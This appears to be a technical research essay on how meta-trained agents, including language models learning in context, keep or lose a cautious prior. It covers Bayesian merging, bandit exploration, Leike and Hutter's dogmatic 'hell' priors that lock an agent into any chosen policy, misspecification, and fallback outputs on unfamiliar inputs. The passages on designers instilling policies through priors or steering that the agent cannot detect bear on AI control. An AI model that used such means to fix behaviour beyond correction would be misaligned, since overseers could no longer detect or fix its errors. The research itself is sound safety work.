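The levers are a simple case of a general result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Two observers start with different probabilities, *P* and *Q*, for everything that could happen in an endless stream of data, and both update by Bayes' rule as they watch the same stream. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives the statement and a proof. If *Q* gives zero probability to every event that *P* gives zero, then

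$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0$$

with probability one according to *Q*. Here *A* ranges over all events, including events about the distant future. If we take *Q* to be the true process and *P* the agent's belief, the condition is that the agent hasn't ruled out anything that can really happen. When the condition fails, the gap can stay at its maximum of 1 forever.

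The theorem gives no rate, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, collects bounds that do. Suppose an agent predicts wins and losses, its prior gives the true process a weight *w*, and the true chance of a win is always at least ε away from one half. Compared with someone who knows the true process, the agent can then expect to make at most

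$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\varepsilon}$$

extra wrong predictions, however long it goes on. For a good lever ε is 0.3. That allows fewer than 8 extra mistakes with a prior of one in ten, and fewer than 42 with a prior of one in 262,000.

A prior washes out more slowly when the possibilities form a continuum. In an example from QuantEcon, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but *d<sub>n</sub>* has fallen from 0.99 to just 0.23. Halving it from there would take about four times as many flips.

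The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how the posterior concentrates for this coin. If the prior density is continuous and positive around the true rate *p*, then as the number of flips *n* grows, the posterior approaches a normal curve that doesn't depend on the prior. The curve is centred on the observed frequency and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't strictly cover this coin, because both observers spread their beliefs over all possible rates and so give a rate of exactly 65% zero probability.

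By filling the training set with mediocre levers, a designer can produce caution that lasts for ten net wins and still include about a thousand good levers in every million. Suppose training levers can have any win rate, and the agent has the sceptic's prior, which is the belief of someone who thought every rate equally likely and then saw seven losses. Each real win cancels one of these imaginary losses, so the agent pulls after eight net wins. With nine imaginary losses, it pulls after ten. Under that prior, one lever in 1,024 wins more than half the time, compared with one in 262,000 when there are only two types. The two original levers are so different that a few wins are enough to tell them apart, whereas on a graded scale a short winning streak may well come from a mediocre lever.

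### When the agent has to pull the lever itself

So far, someone else has pulled the unknown lever. Now suppose the agent plays *N* rounds, chooses a lever in each, and sees the unknown lever's result only when it pulls that lever. If it never does, it gathers no evidence about the lever, so its posterior stays at the prior and its caution lasts.

Whether it ever pulls depends on how many rounds it has. A sensible trial is to pull once, stop after a loss, and after a win carry on until the losses catch up with the wins. On a bad lever this takes 1.33 pulls on average. On a good one it takes about 0.6*N* + 0.73, because the agent usually keeps pulling to the end. Since a good lever gains as much per pull as a bad one loses, the trial is worthwhile when

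$$0.6N + 0.73 > 1.33 \times (\text{odds against "good"}).$$

At odds of 9 to 1 against the lever being good, the agent tries it only if the episode has at least 19 rounds. At 99 to 1 it needs 219 rounds, and with one good lever in 262,000 it needs about 583,000. The required number of rounds grows in proportion to the odds, while the number of net wins needed to persuade an observer grows only with the logarithm of the odds. A cautious prior that four observed wins would overcome can last through a 200-round episode if the agent has to risk losses to get its own evidence.

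Even an agent that tries the lever can return to caution too soon. With 19 rounds and a 10% prior, it gives up on a good lever about 40% of the time and never learns of its mistake. It gives up either because the first pull loses or because later losses catch up with the wins.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a player who chooses optimally between two slot machines can settle permanently on the worse one. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that this holds only if the player discounts future rewards. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that without discounting, the corresponding strategy leads to complete learning, since a player with unlimited patience can always justify another experiment.

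In meta-training, the designer sets the horizon by choosing how long episodes last. If one lever in ten is good and episodes last 18 rounds, the best policy is never to pull. As the network approaches that policy during training, histories that contain pulls become rare, so fewer and fewer weight updates train its response to a win. If someone later shows it a winning lever, its response may depend more on early training, when it still played badly, than on any prior.

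### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) studied an extreme case of self-preserving caution in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They analysed AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all environments a computer could simulate, with rewards between 0 and 1. They showed that for any computable policy there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount ε.

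The proof builds an environment that behaves just like the agent's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. They give this environment a prior weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, so the environment has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. As with Cohen and Hutter's trap model, evidence can't distinguish it from the mixture while the agent conforms, so this share never changes. Deviating can then earn at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, and conforming earns more than ε.

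Less extreme beliefs are often enough to keep an agent cautious. If the familiar policy is worth 0.5 and nothing can be worth more than 1, an agent that assigns hell a probability above one half will never leave that policy. If the policy is worth only 0.01, that probability may have to exceed 99%. Caution is therefore easier to maintain when the safe option is worth more.

This is consistent with the merging theorem. The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some probability, including the true one, so the agent's predictions of what it will see converge on the truth. But they converge only for the policy it follows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that the agent learns the value of its own actions, but not the value of actions it doesn't take.

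The result is stronger when the agent's lifetime is finite. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one throughout. So a designer who wants caution to last a whole episode can, in principle, always find a prior that makes it do so. But the construction works just as well for a harmful or useless policy, and the agent will not discover the error. To produce such a prior through meta-training, the designer would have to include tasks in which deviating from the cautious policy is ruinous, and make them common enough to outweigh the tasks in which deviating helps.

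The standard fix is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. With a 10% prior on "good" and a fresh draw each round, such an agent takes ten rounds on average to first pull the lever. This helps if the dogmatic prior was a mistake, but if a designer chose it on purpose, the added exploration also removes the intended caution.

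### Do language models update like this?

These calculations assume an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested how well that assumption describes language models that learn from examples in their context. They derived the curve an ideal Bayesian learner would follow as examples of one task accumulate. In its simplest form, the probability it gives to the next example, after *n* examples, is

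$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-},$$

where *P*⁺ is the probability of such an example under the right task, *P*⁻ its probability under the competing tasks, and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ the prior weights of the two. *K* measures how much evidence the model extracts from each example. For an unbroken run of wins on the original lever, with *K* = 1 and a 10% prior, the predicted chance of another win goes from 26% to 38%, 58% and 73%.

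Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type networks on text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each. Training drew on all five equally often, so their priors should have been equal. The priors recovered by fitting the formula were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples gave a higher *K*. When the formula was fitted to only the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with a normalised error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. It had no such advantage on complete curves. They conclude that the networks' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim that the networks are Bayesian.

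Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks, training them further on text from just one of the five processes. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the prior over the processes but left the networks' knowledge of each process largely intact. The prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also damaged the networks' knowledge of the processes, even the favoured one, and all the formulas then fitted less well. The team also found that instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviour in a deployed model, but enough evidence in the context could still outweigh that prior.

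If light fine-tuning makes a model cautious in the same way, the caution is a skewed prior and should fade as evidence comes in. This is an inference from how the models predict, because the experiments included no safe option and no losses.

Later work supports the general picture but changes the rate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take up patterns of answers that they initially find improbable. In their model the log odds are *b* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>, where *b* is the prior log odds, *N* the number of examples and γ the strength of the evidence. Because α lies between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The belief tips over at

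$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula's predictions correlated with held-out behaviour at 0.98 across five sets of yes-or-no questions. The fit is to averages over many contexts, not to single answers.

A cautious prior would last much longer if each new observation counted for less than the one before. Suppose α is one half and a single win still multiplies the odds by 4. An agent that sees only wins then holds out until the tenth if good levers are rarer than one in 65. A strict Bayesian would hold out that long only if they were rarer than one in 262,000, and at that rarity the first agent would hold out for 81 wins. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a similar formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from context. It attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between observations, and proposes that models start more sceptical of complex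 hypotheses than of simple ones.

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the prior without retraining, by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, a technique called steering. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log odds in proportion to the vector's size, regardless of context. In principle, a designer could use steering to lower a model's prior on "good" without including any rare levers in training. But steering had no clear effect in some models, and the pattern did not hold for large vectors.

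Other recent results count against a strictly Bayesian reading. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) had models track dice and other random sources whose properties changed over time. These models departed from Bayes' rule more regularly, with beliefs that resembled Bayesian posteriors in which older evidence gradually loses weight.

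Forgetting old evidence could preserve caution or destroy it, depending on whether the model also discounts its prior. If each pull counts only 60% as much as the one after it and the prior keeps its full weight, even an endless run of wins counts for no more than two and a half wins at full weight. That is enough to overcome a prior of 1 to 9, but a prior of 1 to 99 would never wash out. If the model discounts its prior at the same rate as old evidence, caution fades with every pull, even when wins and losses are evenly balanced.

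## What does a learned prior do with a task that training ruled out?

When evidence from a good lever outweighs an agent's cautious prior, the result is harmless because the lever really is good. But the same calculation can make the agent confident of something false when the lever is of a kind that training never contained.

Suppose an unknown lever pays +1 on each of its first twenty pulls and −100 on the twenty-first. The agent has trained only on the original good and bad levers, one in ten of which were good. It watches someone else make the first twenty pulls. After ten wins, its odds that the lever is good are 4¹⁰ to 9, or about 116,500 to 1. After twenty, they are about 122 billion to 1. The agent then makes the twenty-first pull itself and loses 100.

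### Zero stays zero

A task's posterior probability is proportional to its prior, so a task that training never drew stays at zero whatever the history. The probabilities must still add up to one, so a Bayes-optimal agent divides all its belief among the tasks it knows, even if none of them fits. A statistician watching the lever might have doubted that it was good, since a good lever wins twenty times in a row only about 1.2% of the time. But the agent's posterior depends only on how well "good" predicts the wins compared with "bad", and a bad lever would almost never produce such a run.

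Bayes' rule gives no answer after the −100, because neither kind of lever ever pays that amount and the agent has to divide zero by zero. If the agent records only wins and losses, the −100 counts as an ordinary loss and the odds fall to about 30 billion to 1, so it pulls again. If every later pull also lost 100, the agent would lose nineteen times, 1,900 in all, before the odds fell below even.

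With a few trap levers in training, the agent would refuse the twenty-first pull after twenty straight wins. A trap lever always wins its first twenty pulls, while a good lever wins each with probability 0.8, so twenty wins multiply the odds of a trap against a good lever by 1.25²⁰, or about 87. The next pull gains 0.6 on average if the lever is good and loses 100 if it is a trap, so the agent refuses once those odds exceed 0.006. One trap in about 14,000 training levers is enough to exceed them.

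### The nearest training task

In 1966, Robert Berk showed where a posterior ends up when none of the available models is right. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews this result and what followed from it. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

$$D(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x g(x)\,\ln\frac{g(x)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

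where *g*(*x*) is the true probability of outcome *x* and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) its probability under task θ. A lever that wins 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.10 from a good lever and 0.38 from a bad one, so the posterior settles on "good". It also becomes extremely confident. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the odds are again 122 billion to 1 in favour of a lever that wins 80% of the time, although such a lever would do this badly less than four times in a million.

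In this case the mistake is harmless. A lever that wins 60% of the time returns 0.2 per pull on average, so the agent is right to pull it, though it earns less than it expects. With these payoffs, the best action in the nearer of the two tasks is also the right choice for any steady win rate. A mistake can be harmful when two tasks produce similar observations but require different actions, because the divergence measures how well a task predicts observations, not how much reward a mistake loses. For example, the trap lever looks much more like a good lever than a bad one for twenty pulls.

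Jewson notes that a prior loses influence as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a wrong set of models. When the models are wrong, the spread of the posterior also stops being a reliable guide to the size of the error. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which more data made the results worse. They fitted an ordinary regression model, which assumes equally large noise everywhere, to data in which the size of the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on models with more and more parameters.

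Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises each likelihood to a power *w*, usually below 1, so each observation counts for less. With *w* = ½, a win on the lever only doubles the odds. The odds on "good" are then 114 to 1 after ten wins, but after twenty they reach 116,500 to 1, the same odds that ordinary updating reaches after ten. The method chooses *w* from the data and tends to lower it when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. An unbroken run of wins concentrates the posterior quickly, so the method probably wouldn't lower *w* for the trap lever.

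### Where the network and the ideal agent part ways

A trained network would fall into the trap too. Twenty wins in a row occur in about one training episode in 870, and the lever is good in nearly all of those episodes, so training reinforces pulling it. But after the −100, the ideal agent's behaviour no longer predicts the network's, because training never produced that history. The network might stop pulling at once or continue, depending on its architecture, its initial weights and the details of optimisation.

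Training also has little influence on what a network predicts after histories that are possible but very rare, as Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a history occurs in one episode in a million, replacing the network's next thousand predictions with fifty-fifty guesses raises the average loss per episode by at most a thousandth of a bit, because each guess adds at most one bit of loss when the history occurs. A network can therefore come that close to the best possible training score while guessing at random after the rare history.

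More generally, suppose a network's average loss exceeds the minimum by η. On a task with prior probability *w*, an ideal predictor's total error is at most on the order of log(1/*w*), but the network's can be larger by roughly η/*w*. For a trap lever with a prior of one in 145,000 and η of a thousandth of a bit, log(1/*w*) is about 17 and η/*w* is about 145. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the extra error is at most about 0.7η, so the designer won't see the problem in the average score. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training finds such networks. But one trap in 145,000, though enough to make an ideal agent cautious, may have no effect on a real agent.

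### Training on more tasks

Networks sometimes do better than the ideal agent on tasks missing from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that were each defined by a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to sixteen examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict every output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution, trained the network only on those, and tested it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

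They compared it with two ideal estimators. One has the training tasks as its prior, so its estimate is an average of their weight lists, with lists that fit the examples better counting more. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal for someone who knows the normal distribution but has no list of tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like a memorising estimator, a Bayesian estimator whose prior contains only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and clearly outperformed the memorising estimator on new tasks. Further training on the same tasks made the network more like the memorising estimator when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above.

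The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, which is slow compared with how fast the space of possible tasks grows. Weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold. Extra layers raised it in small networks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They write the log odds that a network memorises its training tasks instead of using the general strategy as

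$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C.$$

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much memorising lowers the training loss, and Δ*C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α are fitted, and a third constant scales the penalty. With those three constants, the formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers in regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn.

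Early in training the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the loss term can overtake the penalty, and the network goes back to memorising. Adding training tasks delays this switch more than proportionally, while larger networks penalise complexity less and memorise more. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold a network only gets closer to the general strategy with training. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because their networks moved slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If they are right, a designer who tests a network halfway through training can't assume that the finished one will treat new tasks the same way. The switch may never happen, though, if there are so many tasks that the two strategies give nearly the same predictions.

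### Leaving out a whole region

In these experiments, training had left out individual tasks but no particular kind of task. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left out a whole region of tasks. Their tasks were also linear, with ten weights, and every weight vector had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose one point as the pole and trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of it, a region called a spherical cap. They trained twelve networks, with caps of 15°, 30° and so on up to 180°, which covers the whole sphere. They then gave each network contexts of 50 examples from tasks in narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

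Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap, but their errors grew outside it. Above about 120°, errors were low over the whole sphere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. The transition stayed near 120° when the networks had more or fewer weights, or three or two layers instead of ten, but it moved to about 135° when the outputs were noisy. Similar transitions appeared in a classification task and in regression with small nonlinear functions, at angles from about 60° to 135°.

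A Bayes-optimal estimator with the cap as its prior could not have done this, because it gives tasks outside the cap no weight. At best, it picks the nearest task inside. With a cap of 120° and a test task 175° from the pole, the nearest allowed task is 55° away. Predicting with that task gives a mean squared error of about 0.85, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The networks succeeded outside the cap because they had not learned the Bayes-optimal solution to their training problem.

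Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying both the width of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded on new tasks inside it but failed on the rest of the sphere. Networks succeeded across the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap, so a large number of similar tasks did not make up for a narrow range.

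But the excluded tasks weren't very different from the training tasks. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions and 75% in three. Once a cap is wider than 90°, every task outside it is a training task with all its signs reversed. The network had to extend one rule to the remaining cases of the same kind, a much smaller step than going from levers to doors. Goddard and colleagues mention other studies in which transformers failed after a different sort of change, for instance when the inputs came from a new distribution or when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks.

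*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how unfamiliar a task is. It derives a formula for the test error of a simplified transformer that does linear regression, when training and test tasks vary in different directions. One part of the error grows when the test tasks vary mostly in directions in which the training tasks varied little. This part also predicted which sets of test tasks an ordinary two-layer transformer would find harder, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity.

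In the simplified model, adding distinct training tasks reduced the error on well-aligned test tasks but could increase it on poorly aligned ones. By analogy, suppose the training levers differ in colour, position and win rate, but none of them changes its payoffs partway through. Training on another million such levers might make a network worse at recognising one whose payoffs get worse.

### Does diversity preserve the skew?

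To be cautious on a new kind of task, a network must be able to handle the task and must still expect unfamiliar options to be usually bad. Diverse training helps it handle new tasks but might remove that expectation. None of these studies measured caution, so any conclusions about it must be inferred from their results, which support different answers.

The results of Raventós and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Above the threshold, their networks matched the best estimator for the distribution that the training tasks were drawn from. When that was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one, the networks learned the estimator suited to it. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the general strategy also uses the distribution that the tasks came from as its prior. So if a designer draws win rates from a distribution weighted towards bad levers,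 and trains a network on enough of them, the network's prior should be that most new levers from the same source are bad.

The spherical-cap results suggest the opposite. With few examples, networks trained on narrow caps outperformed ordinary least squares, which fits the examples without a prior, because training had already narrowed down roughly where on the sphere the answer could lie. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. If a lever agent changed in the same way, the training that let it cope with new tasks would also make it less cautious. It would judge each lever only by that lever's record and pull after a single win, while an agent with a 10% prior on "good" waits for two net wins.

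But the tasks in a wide cap have little skew for a network to lose. The average of all the tasks in a 15° cap is a vector of length 0.97, so a network that has learned the cap can predict a lot about the next task. For a 90° cap the length is 0.26, and for a 120° cap only 0.04. A network could have kept the prior of the 120° cap perfectly and still behaved much like least squares. Testing whether diversity erases a skew would require training on tasks from the whole sphere, with most of them drawn from one side.

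Episode length probably matters as well. A prior improves predictions mainly in the first few steps, when there is little evidence. Goddard and colleagues averaged the training loss over 50 predictions, although without noise ten examples are enough to determine the ten weights exactly. Ignoring the prior would therefore have raised the average loss only slightly. In shorter episodes, or with noisier evidence, using the skew lowers the average loss more, so training favors it more strongly.

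### A prior that widens away from the training tasks

One remedy is to make the learned prior deliberately vague wherever the training tasks give little information. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, found that existing meta-learning methods were often grossly overconfident when data were scarce. Their method treats the prior as a probability distribution over whole functions and regularises those functions directly during meta-training, which pushes predictions towards high uncertainty in regions that the training tasks don't cover. It did significantly better than other meta-learners at Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm looks for the best setting of a system in as few trials as possible.

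A related method, *PACOH* (2020), penalises complex priors that are unlikely to help on unseen tasks. Without such a penalty, a meta-learner can overfit to its training tasks and do worse than a system that learns each task from scratch.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent cautious, though. An agent that maximises expected reward is neutral towards uncertainty, and many Bayesian optimisation algorithms favour uncertain options because the best setting may be among them. A wide prior therefore makes an agent hold back only if it spreads further towards low rewards than high ones, or if the agent also has a pessimistic decision rule.

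The prior also has to include the right kind of alternative. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in a good lever and in a flexible alternative, under which the lever has some steady win rate and every rate is equally likely. The flexible alternative gives *n* wins in a row a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). After ten wins it is slightly less probable than "good", but after twenty it is about four times as probable. The agent then correctly concludes that this probably isn't a good lever of the familiar kind. But the flexible alternative gives the next pull a 95% chance of winning, so the agent is more inclined to pull than before. To expect the −100, it would need an alternative in which payoffs can suddenly change, and a designer would have to think of including one.

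It can also be difficult in practice to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. This is fairly easy when inputs are numbers, such as the temperature and pressure in a chemical plant, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between a lever and a door.

### Training on nearly everything

The alternative is to rule out as little as possible. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method from the 1960s, has a prior over every computer program that could have produced the data. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more, but no computable pattern has a probability of zero. The method can't be computed, but Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate it in *Learning Universal Predictors* by meta-training networks on the outputs of random programs.

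The researchers wrote the programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks of several designs to predict the output one symbol at a time. Larger networks predicted better. The trained networks also did better than chance on other kinds of sequence, including fifteen algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string, though the gain in accuracy there was small and came from the transformers.

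Even on familiar kinds of data, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024. LSTMs, an older type of network with a running memory, did better. An unusually long episode may therefore fall outside what a cautious agent's training covered, even if every lever in it is familiar.

A universal prior includes the trap lever, but may not give it enough weight for an agent to avoid it. Suppose the only two candidates are a program that always gives a reward of +1 and one that gives +1 twenty times and then −100. As with Cohen and Hutter's trap model, the first twenty rewards can't distinguish them. An expected-reward agent refuses the twenty-first pull only if the trap program has more than a hundredth of the other's weight. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the trap program can be at most six bits longer, or seven if the loss is doubled.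 Instructions for counting to twenty and then changing the reward would probably take more than six bits.

The designer can adjust the weights, however. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a different distribution over programs still yields a universal predictor under mild conditions, chiefly that every finite program text keeps a probability above zero. They adjusted the distribution to make interesting programs 137 times as common. A designer could do the same for programs with delayed losses, which would combine very wide support with a skew towards caution. They did not try this, and their networks only predicted sequences rather than choosing between actions.

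The theory also guarantees less for real networks than for the ideal method. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng are less pessimistic because their approximate predictors still do well on average. But the extra error they allow on a single task can double with each additional bit in the task's program.

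Li and Teng also show how to protect a particular family of tasks. If a designer gives that family a share λ of the training episodes, the bound on the network's average extra error there has terms on the order of log(1/λ) and η/λ, however rare the family was before. For trap levers with a 1% share and η of a thousandth of a bit, these terms are about 7 and 0.1, compared with 17 and 145 when the share was one in 145,000. The guarantee applies only to families the designer thinks to add.

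## What do networks fall back on when an input is unfamiliar?

A network has to produce some output even for an input unlike anything in its training. Many researchers expected that output to be arbitrary and often overconfident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it often follows a simple pattern instead. As inputs get stranger, a network's outputs tend to drift towards one fixed answer, which is close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

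$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i),$$

where the *y*<sub>i</sub> are the correct outputs in the training data and *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

The constant a network falls back on depends on its loss. A classifier trained in the usual way falls back on how common each category was, so if a tenth of its training pictures showed cars, it gives "car" a probability of about 10%. A network trained to minimise squared error falls back on the average of its training targets. A network that predicts both a value and a margin of error falls back on the overall average and spread of the targets, so its margin of error grows. This growth rules out the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero.

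Kang and colleagues found the pattern with these three losses on eight datasets, which included product reviews and photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces. Some of the unfamiliar inputs were blurred or noisy versions of familiar ones. Others were sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant.

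They report the pattern for both convolutional networks and transformers, but the evidence for transformers comes from only one of the eight datasets, the product reviews. Of the unfamiliar reviews, they kept only those the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are often less sure of the answers they get wrong, so this selection may explain part of the effect.

### Fading features

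Each layer of a network multiplies its input features φ by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a list of numbers *b*, called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to the few directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so *W*φ is smaller. The next layer weakens the signal further, and by the last layers the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

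Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and in a larger image network. They also calculated what two of the smaller networks would output if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero. Both outputs were close to the best constant.

The theory covers a simplified kind of deep network. It shows that training can leave each layer responding almost entirely to one direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. It also shows that the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between categories. The bias therefore matches the best constant prediction only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they do.

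### When abstaining is the best constant answer

In an experiment on CIFAR10, the agent either names the category of a picture or abstains. It earns +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the agent always names the same category, it is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

For a network trained to predict the reward of each action, the best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it should abstain more often as pictures get stranger.

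A small drop in the signal may be enough to make the agent abstain. On a clear picture of a car, the network should predict +1 for "car", which is 4.5 above the constant of −3.5. If a strange picture leaves only a fraction *s* of that signal, the prediction becomes −3.5 + 4.5*s*. This is below zero when *s* is less than 7/9, so the agent abstains once the signal has lost more than about 22% of its strength.

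A standard classifier learns only which category is right. Abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, so the best constant answer doesn't include it. As images become less familiar, the classifier's probabilities become more even, but it still picks whichever category is slightly more probable than the rest.

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR10 and three other image datasets. As the pictures became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often, while the classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the pictures became less familiar. It came fairly close to a reference policy that the researchers calibrated on the unfamiliar pictures, though they don't present it as the best available method. The reference policy was also a classifier, with a rule to abstain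 when its confidence was below 80%, the threshold for these rewards, which shows that a classifier can be cautious too if someone takes the rewards into account afterwards.

With ten categories, abstaining is the best constant answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one ninth of the reward for a right one. If the penalty is smaller, the same drift toward the best constant answer produces an agent that guesses on unfamiliar pictures.

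The digit game at the start is a borderline case. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and the safe action 0.25. Always naming the same digit scores about 0.1 on average, so the safe action is the best constant answer. But if the network predicts rewards in this way, the signal has to fall below one sixth of its normal strength before the safe action has the higher predicted reward. That may be why the ordinary network so rarely chose the safe action on pictures of clothing.

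### Caution without a prior

The agent abstains on unfamiliar pictures because abstaining was the best action on average in training, and the network reverts to that action when a picture contains too little signal. It has not learned that unfamiliar pictures are dangerous, and it did not need to see any in training. A learned link between surface cues and actions can therefore still work on inputs it was never fitted to. For example, an agent that has learned only to avoid red levers might still refuse to open a strange door, if refusing was the best action on average in training.

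The mix of levers that gives an ideal agent a cautious prior can also give a real network a cautious fallback. When one lever in ten is good, always pulling the unknown lever loses 0.48 per episode on average, so the best constant action is to pull the safe lever. When six in ten are good, always pulling the unknown lever gains 0.12 per episode on average, and the fallback is to pull it.

The network falls back on a fixed output, which is only as safe as its effect in the new task. If the first of two outputs meant "safe lever" throughout training but means "open the door" in the new task, the fallback opens the door. If the safe lever's position varies during training, no fixed output is reliably safe. When the lever is on the left in half the episodes, always choosing either side loses 0.24 on average. A designer who varies surface details to teach a general rule may therefore remove a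 fallback that would have worked without that rule.

Such a fallback might also last longer than a cautious prior, because it depends on how strange the input is and so could persist through a long run of good results. But a meta-trained agent also takes in its record of wins and losses, and two wins at a door may look just like two wins at a lever. If the signal from that record stays strong, the agent could open the door as readily as it would pull the lever. The picture experiments can't show whether the fallback would last, because each picture was a separate decision with no history.

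### Strange inputs that leave the network confident

Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, its features became larger than usual instead of smaller, and its outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but when they were covered in speckled noise it estimated higher ages instead, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can still contain features that the network responds to strongly.

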